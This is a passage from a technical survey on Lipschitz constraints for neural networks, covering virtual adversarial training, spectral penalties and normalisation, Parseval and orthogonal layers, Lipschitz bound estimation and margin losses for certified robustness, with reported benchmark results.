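VAT measures how much the output changes for a perturbation of roughly fixed length. Dividing that change by the perturbation's length gives the ratio in the definition of a Lipschitz constant. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, used VAT's power iteration to find pairs of inputs with a high ratio and penalised the amount by which the ratio exceeded a chosen limit. VAT is a special case of this method, with a limit of zero, a fixed perturbation length and a proper distance between distributions in place of the KL divergence, which is not a true distance because it is not symmetric.

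Terjék mainly used the penalty to train image generators, where one network must be approximately 1-Lipschitz. Earlier researchers had tried penalising the ratio directly on randomly chosen pairs of inputs, but this worked only on toy problems. Choosing the pairs by power iteration made the same penalty practical. Terjék also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 4,000 labels and got 82.46% test accuracy with VAT and 83.54% with a version that measures changes in the logits. The penalty cannot guarantee a limit on the ratio, because it acts only near the inputs where training applies it and the search can miss violations.

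The fixed length ε also limits how much VAT can improve ordinary accuracy. Suzuki and Sato (2020), in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, point out that VAT does not connect two images of the same class that are more than 2ε apart, but a larger ε may carry an image across the true boundary into another class. They therefore search for the worst transformation among those that should leave the class unchanged, such as shifts, distortions and colour changes. They use the same power iteration, but apply it to the transformation's parameters instead of individual pixels. This improved accuracy over VAT on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with few labels. Suzuki and Sato also raise ε gradually from zero during training, because VAT's perturbations always have length ε, so a fixed ε would test only the surface of the ball around each point.

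A word cannot change by a small amount, so for text, VAT can perturb the embeddings, which are the vectors a language model first converts words or word fragments into. Miyato, Andrew Dai and Ian Goodfellow applied VAT to text classifiers this way in 2016. They first normalised the embeddings, because a network could otherwise make a perturbation of fixed length negligible by learning very long vectors.

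In 2019 Haoming Jiang and colleagues introduced SMART, a method for adapting large pre-trained language models to specific tasks, where a small training set makes overfitting likely. It searches for the small change to the embeddings that most alters the prediction, and penalises that alteration using the symmetric KL divergence, which adds the divergences in both directions. A second component discourages each update from moving the model's predictions far from those of the previous version. As with VAT, the main goal was better performance on ordinary test data. Smoothness around an embedding is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who replaces whole words. Most points near an embedding correspond to no word, and the embedding of a substitute word may lie well outside the region that training has smoothed.

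## Limiting what the weights can amplify: spectral penalties and spectral normalisation

VAT and similar methods smooth a network only around the points where training applies them, and they must search for the direction in which the output changes most. Constraints on the weights require neither data points nor a search. The product of the layers' spectral norms limits how much the network can amplify a change to any input, including inputs unlike the training data.

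Enforcing such constraints by power iteration on the weights also adds far less computation than attacking every training example. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, timed 40 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data on a small version of AlexNet. Ordinary training took 229 seconds without spectral normalisation and 283 seconds with it. Adversarial training with 15 attack steps took 2,917 seconds. Across their networks and datasets, spectral normalisation lengthened ordinary training by between 16% and 84%.

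### Penalising the largest singular value

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary test data. They suspected that networks do badly on test images partly because they are too sensitive to small changes in the input. Adversarial training reduces this sensitivity around the training images, but the test images are unknown during training, so Yoshida and Miyato regularised the weights instead.

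Their argument starts from the fact that a ReLU network is linear in a small neighbourhood of almost any input x. Near x, the whole network multiplies by a single matrix:

W_x = D_L W_L … D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Different inputs switch on different units, but no D can lengthen a vector, so the product bound σ(W₁) × … × σ(W_L) holds at every x, where σ(W) is the spectral norm of W. To keep this product small, Yoshida and Miyato add a penalty to the training loss:

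(λ/2) · Σ σ(W_ℓ)², summed over the layers ℓ

The gradient of the penalty for one layer is λσuvᵀ, where v is the input direction that the layer stretches most and u is the direction of the resulting output. One round of power iteration per update gives σ, u and v.

Weight decay also lowers the spectral norm, but it shrinks every other singular value too. Suppose W is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and the learning rate times λ is 0.1. One step of weight decay gives 2.7 and 0.9, while one step of the spectral penalty gives 2.7 and 1. Yoshida and Miyato argued that a layer may lose information about its input if it shrinks all directions.

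With batches of 4,096 images, the spectral penalty gave the highest test accuracy on all four combinations of network and dataset tested. A DenseNet on CIFAR-100, for example, scored 69.7% with it, 67.1% with weight decay and 63.9% with neither. With batches of 64, the spectral penalty and weight decay each did better on two of the four combinations. Training trades off the spectral penalty against the classification loss, so the user cannot know in advance what spectral norms will result.

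### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, aimed at robustness from the start. If a network has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, a change of length ε can raise its cross-entropy loss by at most √2·L·ε. To keep L small, they pushed every singular value of each hidden layer towards 1 with the penalty

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix and the squared norm adds up the squares of all the entries. The penalty is zero when the columns of W have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A matrix with more columns than rows cannot meet this condition, but for such a matrix the penalty differs only by a constant from the same penalty on WWᵀ, so lowering it makes the rows orthonormal instead.

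After each ordinary training update, Cisse and colleagues take one small step down the penalty, absorbing a factor of 2 into β:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This step replaces each singular value s by s + β(s − s³) without changing the singular vectors. With β = 0.1, a singular value of 1.5 falls to 1.31 and one of 0.5 rises to 0.54. The experiments used much smaller values of β, such as 0.0003 on CIFAR-10, and relied on many updates. In the fully connected networks, the final singular values were tightly clustered around 1.

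To keep the spectral norm at 1, rows of unit length must also be orthogonal. A matrix with two identical rows (1, 0), for example, has a spectral norm of √2, because both rows respond to the same input.

Residual networks need another change because each block adds its input to the output of a few layers. Even if those layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the block can have a constant of 2, so ten blocks could amplify a change in the input by up to 1,024. Cisse and colleagues replaced the sum with a learned weighted average, which keeps each block's constant at or below 1. They used ordinary weight decay on the final layer, so the network as a whole was not 1-Lipschitz.

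They tested wide residual networks against FGSM and measured each perturbation by its ℓ2 norm as a percentage of the image's ℓ2 norm. The table gives accuracy in per cent for perturbations of about 1% and 2.2%.

| Data and training method | No attack | 1% change | 2.2% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.63 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval | 96.28 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 95.49 | 86.75 | 84.87 |
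| CIFAR-10, both | 96.08 | 86.89 | 84.53 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.70 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval | 80.72 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 79.23 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
| CIFAR-100, both | 80.19 | 58.86 | 39.56 |

The Parseval constraint improved accuracy both with and without the attack, but it helped much less than adversarial training against the larger changes. Combining the two did not reliably help, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy against the larger changes was 12 points lower with the combination than with adversarial training alone. The comparison somewhat favours adversarial training because it used the same kind of single-step attack as the test. The constraint also controls ℓ2 sensitivity, whereas FGSM is an ℓ∞ attack.

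Parseval training also spread the network's features across many more directions than weight decay did. In a fully connected network for CIFAR-10, Cisse and colleagues measured the share of directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in each layer's output. In the fourth hidden layer, this share was 56% with Parseval training and 0.5% with weight decay.

### Dividing by the spectral norm

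Spectral normalisation came from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator to produce images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones, and the generator learns from the discriminator's gradient. If the real and generated images do not overlap, a discriminator can separate them perfectly and have a gradient of zero, which leaves the generator with nothing to learn from. Limiting the discriminator's Lipschitz constant helps prevent this.

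Earlier methods penalised the discriminator's gradient at points between real and generated images, but those points move as the generator changes. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, limited the weights instead, replacing each layer's matrix with

W_SN = W / σ(W)

For example, the matrix from the earlier power iteration, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), has singular values √45 and √5. Spectral normalisation divides the matrix by √45, so they become 1 and 1/3. This preserves their ratio, whereas the Parseval penalty would push both towards 1. If every layer has a spectral norm of 1 and the activation functions do not amplify, the product bound for the network is also 1.

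Each layer keeps a vector u, which starts as a random direction. At every training update, the method does the following:

1. Compute v = Wᵀu and rescale it to length 1, then compute u = Wv and rescale that too.
2. Estimate σ(W) as uᵀWv.
3. Run the network with W/σ(W), and use the resulting gradient to update W.
4. Store u for the next update.

One round per update is enough when it starts from the stored u. The gradient in the third step accounts for the dependence of σ on W. Multiplying W by ten leaves W/σ(W) unchanged, so enlarging a layer's weights cannot by itself lower the loss. Miyato and colleagues analysed this gradient and found that the normalisation acts like a penalty on the direction the layer stretches most, with a strength that adapts to the data. This discourages the layer from becoming sensitive to only one direction.

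Miyato and colleagues compared GANs on CIFAR-10 by the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. Spectral normalisation scored 29.3, better than the 34.7 for normalising each row of the weights and the 40.2 for a gradient penalty. A penalty that pushes all singular values towards 1 scored about the same, at 29.0. But on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, GANs trained with that penalty stopped improving early, while those trained with spectral normalisation kept improving. They believed they were the first to produce decent ImageNet pictures with a single generator and discriminator.

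### Spectral normalisation with adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks overfit badly. When Farnia and colleagues trained a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with a 15-step ℓ2 PGD attack, the network correctly classified 99% of attacked training images but only 50% of attacked test images. They used spectral normalisation to close part of this gap.

Their theory extends earlier generalisation bounds to attacked data. It compares the error rate under attack on new data with the share of attacked training examples on which the correct logit fails to beat its rivals by more than a chosen γ. With high probability, the first exceeds the second by at most a term that grows roughly as

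√(Φ / (γ²n))

where n is the number of training examples and Φ measures the network's complexity. The full term also grows with the depth and width of the network, the length of the inputs and the attack budget. For a single-step ℓ2 attack with budget ε,

Φ = [P · (1 + (ε/κ) · P · S)]² · R

P is the product of all the spectral norms, and S is the sum of the same product taken over the first layer, the first two layers, and so on. R is the sum, over the layers, of each layer's total squared singular values divided by its largest squared singular value. The constant κ is a lower bound on the length of the loss gradient.

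The spectral norms appear several times in the bound, so it worsens quickly as they grow. With three layers and ε/κ = 1, if every norm is 1, then P = 1 and S = 3, and the expression in square brackets is 4. If every norm is 2, then P = 8 and S = 2 + 4 + 8 = 14, and the expression is 904. For the same γ and R, this makes the generalisation term 226 times larger.

Smaller weights also produce smaller margins, so the bound improves only if the margins shrink less than the complexity does. They did in experiments by Farnia and colleagues, where margins divided by the complexity measure were much larger in the normalised networks. The bounds became tighter by a factor of about 100 for ordinary training and 100,000 for adversarial training. The proof for attacked data assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although ReLU and smooth activations performed similarly in practice.

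Their version of the method sets a ceiling β instead of forcing every norm to 1:

W_SN = W / max(1, σ(W)/β)

A layer whose norm is already below β stays unchanged. The researchers chose β from four to six candidate values using 500 validation images. The table shows some of their results for PGD training, as percentage accuracy under the attack used in training.

| Data, network and attack norm | Train | Test | Train, normalised | Test, normalised |
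|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet, ℓ2 | 99 | 50 | 92 | 62 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet, ℓ∞ | 99 | 44 | 86 | 54 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception, ℓ∞ | 98 | 48 | 62 | 56 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, ℓ∞ | 98 | 44 | 72 | 53 |
| SVHN, AlexNet, ℓ2 | 100 | 78 | 85 | 81 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network, ℓ2 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 97 |

Spectral normalisation raised test accuracy in 31 of 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method, and left it unchanged, to the nearest per cent, in the other 11. Ordinary regularisers helped less. For AlexNet with ℓ2 PGD training, validation accuracy was 48% with no regulariser, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with spectral normalisation.

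Much of the benefit probably came from reduced overfitting, since accuracy on attacked training images fell in most of these rows while test accuracy rose. Spectral normalisation without adversarial training also made AlexNet more robust, but less than adversarial training did. Each network in the table faced the same attack in training and testing, so the figures are weak evidence of how the networks would handle other attacks.

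### The reshaped convolution kernel

Image classifiers consist largely of convolutional layers, for which the original spectral normalisation divides by the wrong number. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each pixel under the kernel by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. Most layers have several input and output channels, each an image-like grid of values.

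Yoshida and Miyato arranged the kernel's weights as a matrix with one row per output channel and computed the matrix's spectral norm. The 2018 method does the same. This matrix describes what the layer does to a single patch of the image, but neighbouring patches overlap, so one pixel can affect many outputs.

A 3 × 3 kernel with one channel and every weight equal to 1/3 shows the error. Reshaped, it is a single row of nine entries with norm √(9 × 1/9) = 1, so spectral normalisation doesn't change it. But if every pixel in an image has the value c, each output away from the edges is 9 × c/3 = 3c, so the layer triples the pixel values there.

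With an h × w kernel, each pixel belongs to at most hw patches, so the squared lengths of all the patches add up to at most hw times the squared length of the image. The true norm is therefore at most √(hw) times the reshaped norm, or three times for a 3 × 3 kernel. It is also never smaller than the reshaped norm, because an image that is zero outside one patch can already be amplified by at least that much. The original method can therefore underestimate the true norm but never overestimates it.

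Miyato and colleagues noted that stride (how far the kernel moves at each step) and padding at the edges would change the norm only by a fixed factor. A fixed factor is enough for an upper bound, but the actual ratio depends on the weights and changes during training. Cisse and colleagues had allowed for the overlap in 2017 by scaling down the output of each convolution.

Farnia and colleagues measured the effect in their AlexNet. The original method set the reshaped norm of both kernels to the target of 1.60, but the true norms of the two convolutions were 7.72 and 7.45. By the product bound, the two layers together could amplify a change by a factor of up to 57.5, instead of the intended 2.56. Accuracy under attack ended at 100% in training and 55% in validation with the original method, compared with 92% and 60% when the true norms were normalised.

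### Exact norms and cheaper bounds for convolutions

Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, showed how to compute every singular value of a convolution. Their method assumes a stride of 1 and treats the image as if its opposite edges were joined. Under these assumptions, a single-channel convolution rescales any regular wave pattern and may shift it, but otherwise leaves it unchanged. The Fourier transform of the kernel gives the scale factor for each pattern, and the sizes of these factors are the singular values.

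For the kernel of thirds, the constant image has the largest factor, 3. Stripes that repeat every three pixels and average zero have a factor of 0, because the kernel sums over exactly one full cycle.

With m input and m output channels on an n × n grid, each pattern has an m × m matrix in place of a single factor. The layer's singular values are those of all n² matrices together. For 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, this means finding the singular values of 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64 instead of one 65,536 × 65,536 matrix.

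Sedghi and colleagues used the method to cap the singular values of a 32-layer residual network every 100 training steps. A cap of 0.5 reduced its CIFAR-10 test error from 6.2% to 5.3%, but a cap of 0.1 raised it to 6.7%. Capping the singular values usually spreads the kernel over the whole image, so the researchers cut the kernel back to its original size. The norms then meet the cap only approximately. The network also used batch normalisation, whose trainable scale factors can partly undo a limit on the convolution before it.

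Capping the reshaped kernels at a suitable value gave the same best accuracy. The reshaping error may therefore matter little when the norm is used only for regularisation and the strength is tuned by trial. However, the error would make any radius guaranteed using the norm too large.

The assumptions of the exact method often don't hold for real layers. Many layers pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around, and *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) adjusts the singular values computed for wrap-around padding to suit them. For strides above 1, *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that no practical algorithm is known for computing all the singular values, and uses power iteration to find the largest and smallest.

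Farnia and colleagues run power iteration on the convolution itself, applying the layer to a stored image-shaped vector and then applying the layer's transpose, which deep learning software already provides. This handles any stride and padding without building the full matrix. In their tests, it made training at most 11% slower than normalising the reshaped kernel. Like all power iteration, it approaches the true norm from below.

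*Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) gives an upper bound on a convolutional layer's spectral norm that is quick to compute. It reshapes the kernel into a matrix in four different ways, takes the smallest of the four spectral norms and multiplies it by √(hw), where h and w are the kernel's height and width. The bound does not depend on image size. On a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, the first layer's exact norm was 15.9 and the bound was 28.9, while the reshaped norm that spectral normalisation uses works out at about 4.1. In the other layers, the bound was 1.02 to 1.55 times the exact norm. Computing it took at most 0.035 seconds per layer, compared with 0.9 to 16 seconds for the Fourier method.

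### When the product bound is too large

Even with correct norms for every layer, the product bound is loose when consecutive layers stretch different directions. Normalising the layers does not prevent this. Suppose the first layer multiplies the two coordinates of its input by 1 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 1. Each layer has a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound is 1. Together, the layers multiply both coordinates by 0.1, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0.1.

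Because of this slack, a guarantee that uses the product bound gives a radius ten times smaller than it could be. Spectral normalisation also leaves the weights unchanged, since both norms are already 1, so the network's outputs vary ten times less than the limit allows. Stacking ten such pairs would shrink every change by a factor of ten billion, while the bound would stay at 1.

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) estimates how much the product bound overstates the Lipschitz constant. The bound is exact only if the direction in which one layer's output is largest matches the direction that the next layer stretches most. The activation function between them can improve the match only by scaling each unit by a factor between 0 and 1. If both directions are random and the layers are wide, the best possible match is about 1/π. When each layer has one singular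 value much larger than the rest, each activation layer therefore makes the bound too large by a factor of about π. Five linear layers have four activation layers between them, so the bound is too large by a factor of π⁴, or about 97.

Scaman and Virmaux then trained small networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer. With only two inputs, they could search a fine grid of points for the steepest slope and come close to the true constant. They also tested their own method, SeqLip, which bounds each pair of consecutive layers together and so takes some of the mismatch into account.

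| Number of layers | Steepest slope found | SeqLip bound | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.56 | 21.47 | 33.04 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 72.87 | 134.4 |
| 7 | 6.51 | 130.2 | 294.6 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 |

The product bound was about five times too large with four layers and more than 1,000 times too large with ten. SeqLip corrected only part of this overestimate. For AlexNet, the product was 36 million and an approximate version of SeqLip gave 5.5 million. Scaman and Virmaux could not say how close either figure was to the true value. Szegedy and colleagues' smaller figure for AlexNet came from a different set of trained weights.

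### The exact constant and semidefinite bounds

Scaman and Virmaux also proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two linear layers. Each hidden unit can be on or off, and each combination gives a different matrix for the network. Twenty hidden units give about a million combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The proof shows that a fast method for computing the exact constant would also solve a known hard problem, maximising a quadratic function over a cube.

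A practical method must therefore accept some looseness. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, which replaces each activation function with a simple inequality that it always satisfies. Suppose the input to a ReLU changes by Δa and its output by Δz. The output moves in the same direction as the input and no further, so

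Δz · (Δa − Δz) ≥ 0

For a network with one hidden layer, weights W₀ before it and W₁ after it, LipSDP looks for the smallest number ρ, together with a non-negative multiplier tᵢ for each hidden unit, such that

‖W₁Δz‖² + 2 Σ tᵢ Δzᵢ(Δaᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²

holds for every Δx and Δz, with Δa = W₀Δx. In the real network the sum cannot be negative, so the squared change in the output, ‖W₁Δz‖², is at most ρ‖Δx‖². The Lipschitz constant is then at most √ρ. Finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve to its global minimum.

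In the two-layer example with a ReLU in between, the multipliers 0.01 and 1 satisfy the condition with ρ = 0.01. LipSDP therefore gives a bound of 0.1, which is exact, while the product bound gives 1. LipSDP's bound is tighter because it is computed from both layers together, so it reflects the fact that they stretch different directions.

The computation LipSDP needs grows quickly with the size of the network. Using one multiplier per layer instead of one per unit makes the problem smaller but the bound looser. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split LipSDP's large constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones. This speeds up the calculation, particularly for deep networks, without loosening the bound. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes LipSDP as the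 tightest method with a polynomial-time guarantee, but far less scalable than multiplying norms.

The product of norms therefore remains the practical choice for training large networks, and the network can be changed to make the bound tighter, as in Lipschitz-margin training. Exactly orthogonal layers address the mismatch more directly because they stretch every direction equally, so no single most-stretched direction has to line up with the next layer's.

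## Networks built to be 1-Lipschitz, and what they can certify

When every layer of a network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the guaranteed radius is the margin divided by √2, so every prediction can be certified with almost no extra computation. Making the margins large is difficult. A network can satisfy the constraint with outputs that barely change from one input to another, and its guaranteed radii are then correct but close to zero.

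### Why normalised ReLU networks lose gradient

To produce large margins, the network's output should change at close to the maximum permitted rate as the input moves away from the decision boundary. For a single output, this rate is the length of the gradient. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting at the output and multiplying by the transpose of each layer's Jacobian in turn. If no layer can amplify changes in its input, none of these multiplications can lengthen the gradient, so length lost at one layer cannot be recovered at another.

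Spectral normalisation causes some of this loss, because it sets the largest singular value to 1 and usually leaves the others smaller. The matrix normalised earlier, with singular values 1 and 1/3, shortens a gradient in one direction to a third of its length. ReLU causes more, because it blocks the gradient at every inactive unit. If a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) reaches two units and the second is inactive, it becomes (0.6, 0) and its length falls from 1 to 0.6.

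Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, studied networks in which every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the activation function, like ReLU, acts on each unit separately and never decreases. They proved that such a network can have a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere only if it is linear. A nonlinear ReLU network of this kind therefore has a gradient shorter than 1 over part of its input space.

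The absolute value function, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, shows the problem. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using the weights (1, −1) in its first layer and (1, 1) in its second. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2. Dividing each layer's weights by √2 to meet the constraint gives |x|/2, which has only half the permitted slope.

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the units into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges values, so backpropagating through it preserves the gradient's norm. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two. For example, a network with MaxMin can compute |x| exactly. The first layer turns x into (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin reorders this to (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a final layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 returns |x|.

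They used weight matrices whose singular values all equal 1. They proved that any constrained network whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere can be rewritten with such matrices without changing the function it computes.

To see how much each change helps, they trained small 1-Lipschitz networks to estimate the Wasserstein distance between real images and a GAN's images. This distance is the largest gap that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce between its average outputs on the two sets, so a higher estimate means that the network uses more of the slope it is allowed.

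| Weights | Activation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | ReLU | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| Spectral normalisation | MaxMin | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| All singular values near 1 | ReLU | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| All singular values near 1 | MaxMin | 2.16 | 2.08 |

Each change helps by itself, and together they roughly double the score.

The same loss appears in classifiers. Anil and colleagues trained MNIST networks with a permitted Lipschitz constant of 10, but the steepest slope they observed in the ReLU network was only about 8. Tighter limits also forced ReLU networks to keep more units active. In the worst case, about 10% of the units were active on every training image, so they did no nonlinear processing. However, *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that suitable residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

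### Formulas that return an orthogonal matrix

An ordinary gradient step does not keep a matrix orthogonal. Most methods therefore train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute the layer's weights W from it, using a formula that returns an orthogonal matrix for almost any θ. For a fully connected layer, the software can compute W once after training, so prediction takes no more computation than in an ordinary network.

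Anil and colleagues used Björck orthonormalisation. In its simplest form, as Brau and colleagues point out, it repeats the update from Parseval networks with β = ½. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in successive rounds. Anil and colleagues ran two or three rounds per training pass and at least 15 at the end, when the constraint had to hold tightly.

Two other formulas start from A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is −A. One is the matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which is orthogonal when A is skew-symmetric. In two dimensions, if A has rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), exp(A) is a rotation by a radians. Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi applied this series to convolutions in 2021. Each term requires another convolution, even at prediction time, and cutting the series short can leave a layer's Lipschitz constant slightly above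 1.

The Cayley transform, W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, needs a matrix inverse but no series. With the same A, it gives a rotation in the opposite direction by 2·arctan(a), which approaches a half turn as a grows but never reaches it. More generally, Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1.

Almost-orthogonal layers guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 without requiring exact orthogonality. In *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, Prach and Lampert (2022) divide each column i of the weight matrix θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), θᵀθ has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). Both sums are 45, so the method divides θ by √45. Spectral normalisation divides by the same number here, but almost-orthogonal layers don't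 need power iteration to find it.

The resulting singular values are 1 and 1/3, so this layer still shrinks some inputs. If the columns of θ were orthogonal, all the singular values would be 1. Matrices far from orthogonal produce a smaller range of outputs, which makes the loss harder to lower, so training tends to produce nearly orthogonal ones. For a convolution, the amount of computation needed for the rescaling depends on the size of the kernel, not the image.

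### Block reflectors and a 2 × 2 example

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, compute an m × m weight matrix from a narrower matrix V with n columns:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This reverses every vector in the space spanned by the columns of V and leaves every vector at right angles to that space unchanged. Neither operation changes a length, so W is orthogonal. For a 2 × 2 layer, V can be the single column (1, 2). Then VᵀV = 5, and VVᵀ has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), so

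W = I − (2/5)VVᵀ, with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6)

Both columns have length 1, and their dot product is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The layer sends (1, 2) to (−1, −2) and leaves (2, −1) unchanged. If training changes V to (1, 1), W becomes the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0), which is again exactly orthogonal.

The formula needs only a small matrix inverse and no repeated approximation. Lai and colleagues found that an earlier method, which used Newton's iteration to compute a matrix square root, could lose orthogonality from some starting weights, even with 64-bit arithmetic. A single block reflector cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, because W is always symmetric, and a square V of full rank gives only −I. On CIFAR-100, increasing the number of columns in V, n, from m/8 to 3m/4 nearly doubled one network's training time but changed its certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by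 at most half a percentage point.

For convolutions, Lai and colleagues use the Fourier transform to get a matrix for each frequency, then apply the formula to each matrix. This makes the whole convolution orthogonal if the image wraps around at its edges. The layer must transform its input and output on every pass, including at prediction time, and work with complex numbers.

In *Orthogonium*, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) avoid the Fourier transform by building an ordinary kernel whose convolution is orthogonal. Training on ImageNet with this layer took at most 1.13 times as long as with an unconstrained one. Their software library also replaces other standard components that would break the 1-Lipschitz limit. For example, it replaces batch normalisation with a version that subtracts the mean but does not rescale the variance.

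### Training on the set of orthogonal matrices

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does not use the intermediate matrix θ. Each weight matrix W starts orthogonal and stays orthogonal after every update. The optimiser removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, then multiplies W by exp(A), where A is a small skew-symmetric matrix computed from the rest of the gradient.

Computing a full matrix exponential at each step would be too slow. But the learning rate is low in large networks, so A is small and a few terms of the series are enough. Suppose each update rotates a 2 × 2 matrix by 0.03 radians. Using only I + A would lengthen every vector by 0.045% per update, or 57% over 1,000 updates. Adding A²/2 reduces the lengthening over 1,000 updates to 0.01%. To stop the remaining errors from building up, Hu and colleagues reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one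 after every pass through the training data.

This approach does not directly handle convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves the length of every input only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes information between neighbouring positions by shifting a quarter of its channels by one position, with equal numbers moving up, down, left and right. Without the shifts, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

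In each LipNeXt block, an orthogonal matrix mixes the channels before the shift and its transpose reverses the mixing afterwards, so that the shifts do not always affect the same features. The block then applies another orthogonal matrix, followed by an activation function that takes the absolute value of 75% of the channels. This can only flip the signs of gradient components, so it preserves the gradient's length, as sorting does.

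### Losses that enlarge the margin

An ordinary network can lower its cross-entropy loss by scaling up all its logits, which does not make it more robust. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot do this, so it has to divide a limited amount of margin among the training examples. The loss function determines how it divides that margin.

A hinge loss is the most direct choice. It penalises an example by the amount that its margin falls short of √2·ε, the margin that certifies radius ε, and stops once the example reaches this target. Prach and Lampert instead adapted cross-entropy by adding an offset m and a temperature t:

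loss = t · cross-entropy(softmax((F(x) − m·e_y)/t), y)

Here F(x) is the vector of logits, and e_y has a 1 for the correct class y and zeros elsewhere. The offset lowers the correct logit during training, so the network does well only if that logit originally exceeds every other by more than m. Raising all the other logits, as Tsuzuku and colleagues did, has the same effect. A typical offset is again √2·ε.

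The temperature controls how sharply training concentrates on examples below the target. With two classes and a margin of M, the loss pushes the margin up with a strength of

1 / (1 + e^((M − m)/t))

Let m = 0.2. At t = 0.05, an example with a margin of 0.1 gets a push of 0.88, while one with a margin of 0.5 gets only 0.002. At t = 0.5, the pushes are 0.55 and 0.35, so training keeps enlarging margins that already exceed the target. A higher temperature therefore improves certified accuracy at large radii but, as Brau and colleagues note, lowers accuracy on unmodified images.

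Two other losses focus on the strongest competing class. Globally robust networks, which Klas Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021, add an "abstain" class whose score is the runner-up logit plus √2·L·ε. The network certifies an input only if its highest logit exceeds this score, so ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of classes trains it to certify inputs. A later version, EMMA, adjusts the offset for each example according to which class is closest to overtaking the correct one.

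Some earlier methods rewarded larger margins on every example without limit. Lai and colleagues argue that this wastes capacity, because a small Lipschitz constant restricts how well a network can fit large margins on many examples. In their experiment, no example's margin exceeded 2.0, even when they increased the reward. Their logit annealing loss adjusts the logits with an offset and a temperature, then multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)⁵, where p is the resulting softmax probability of the correct class. The factor is 0.59 at p = 0.1, 0.03 at p = 0.5 and 0.00001 at p = 0.9, so examples with comfortable margins contribute almost nothing to training.

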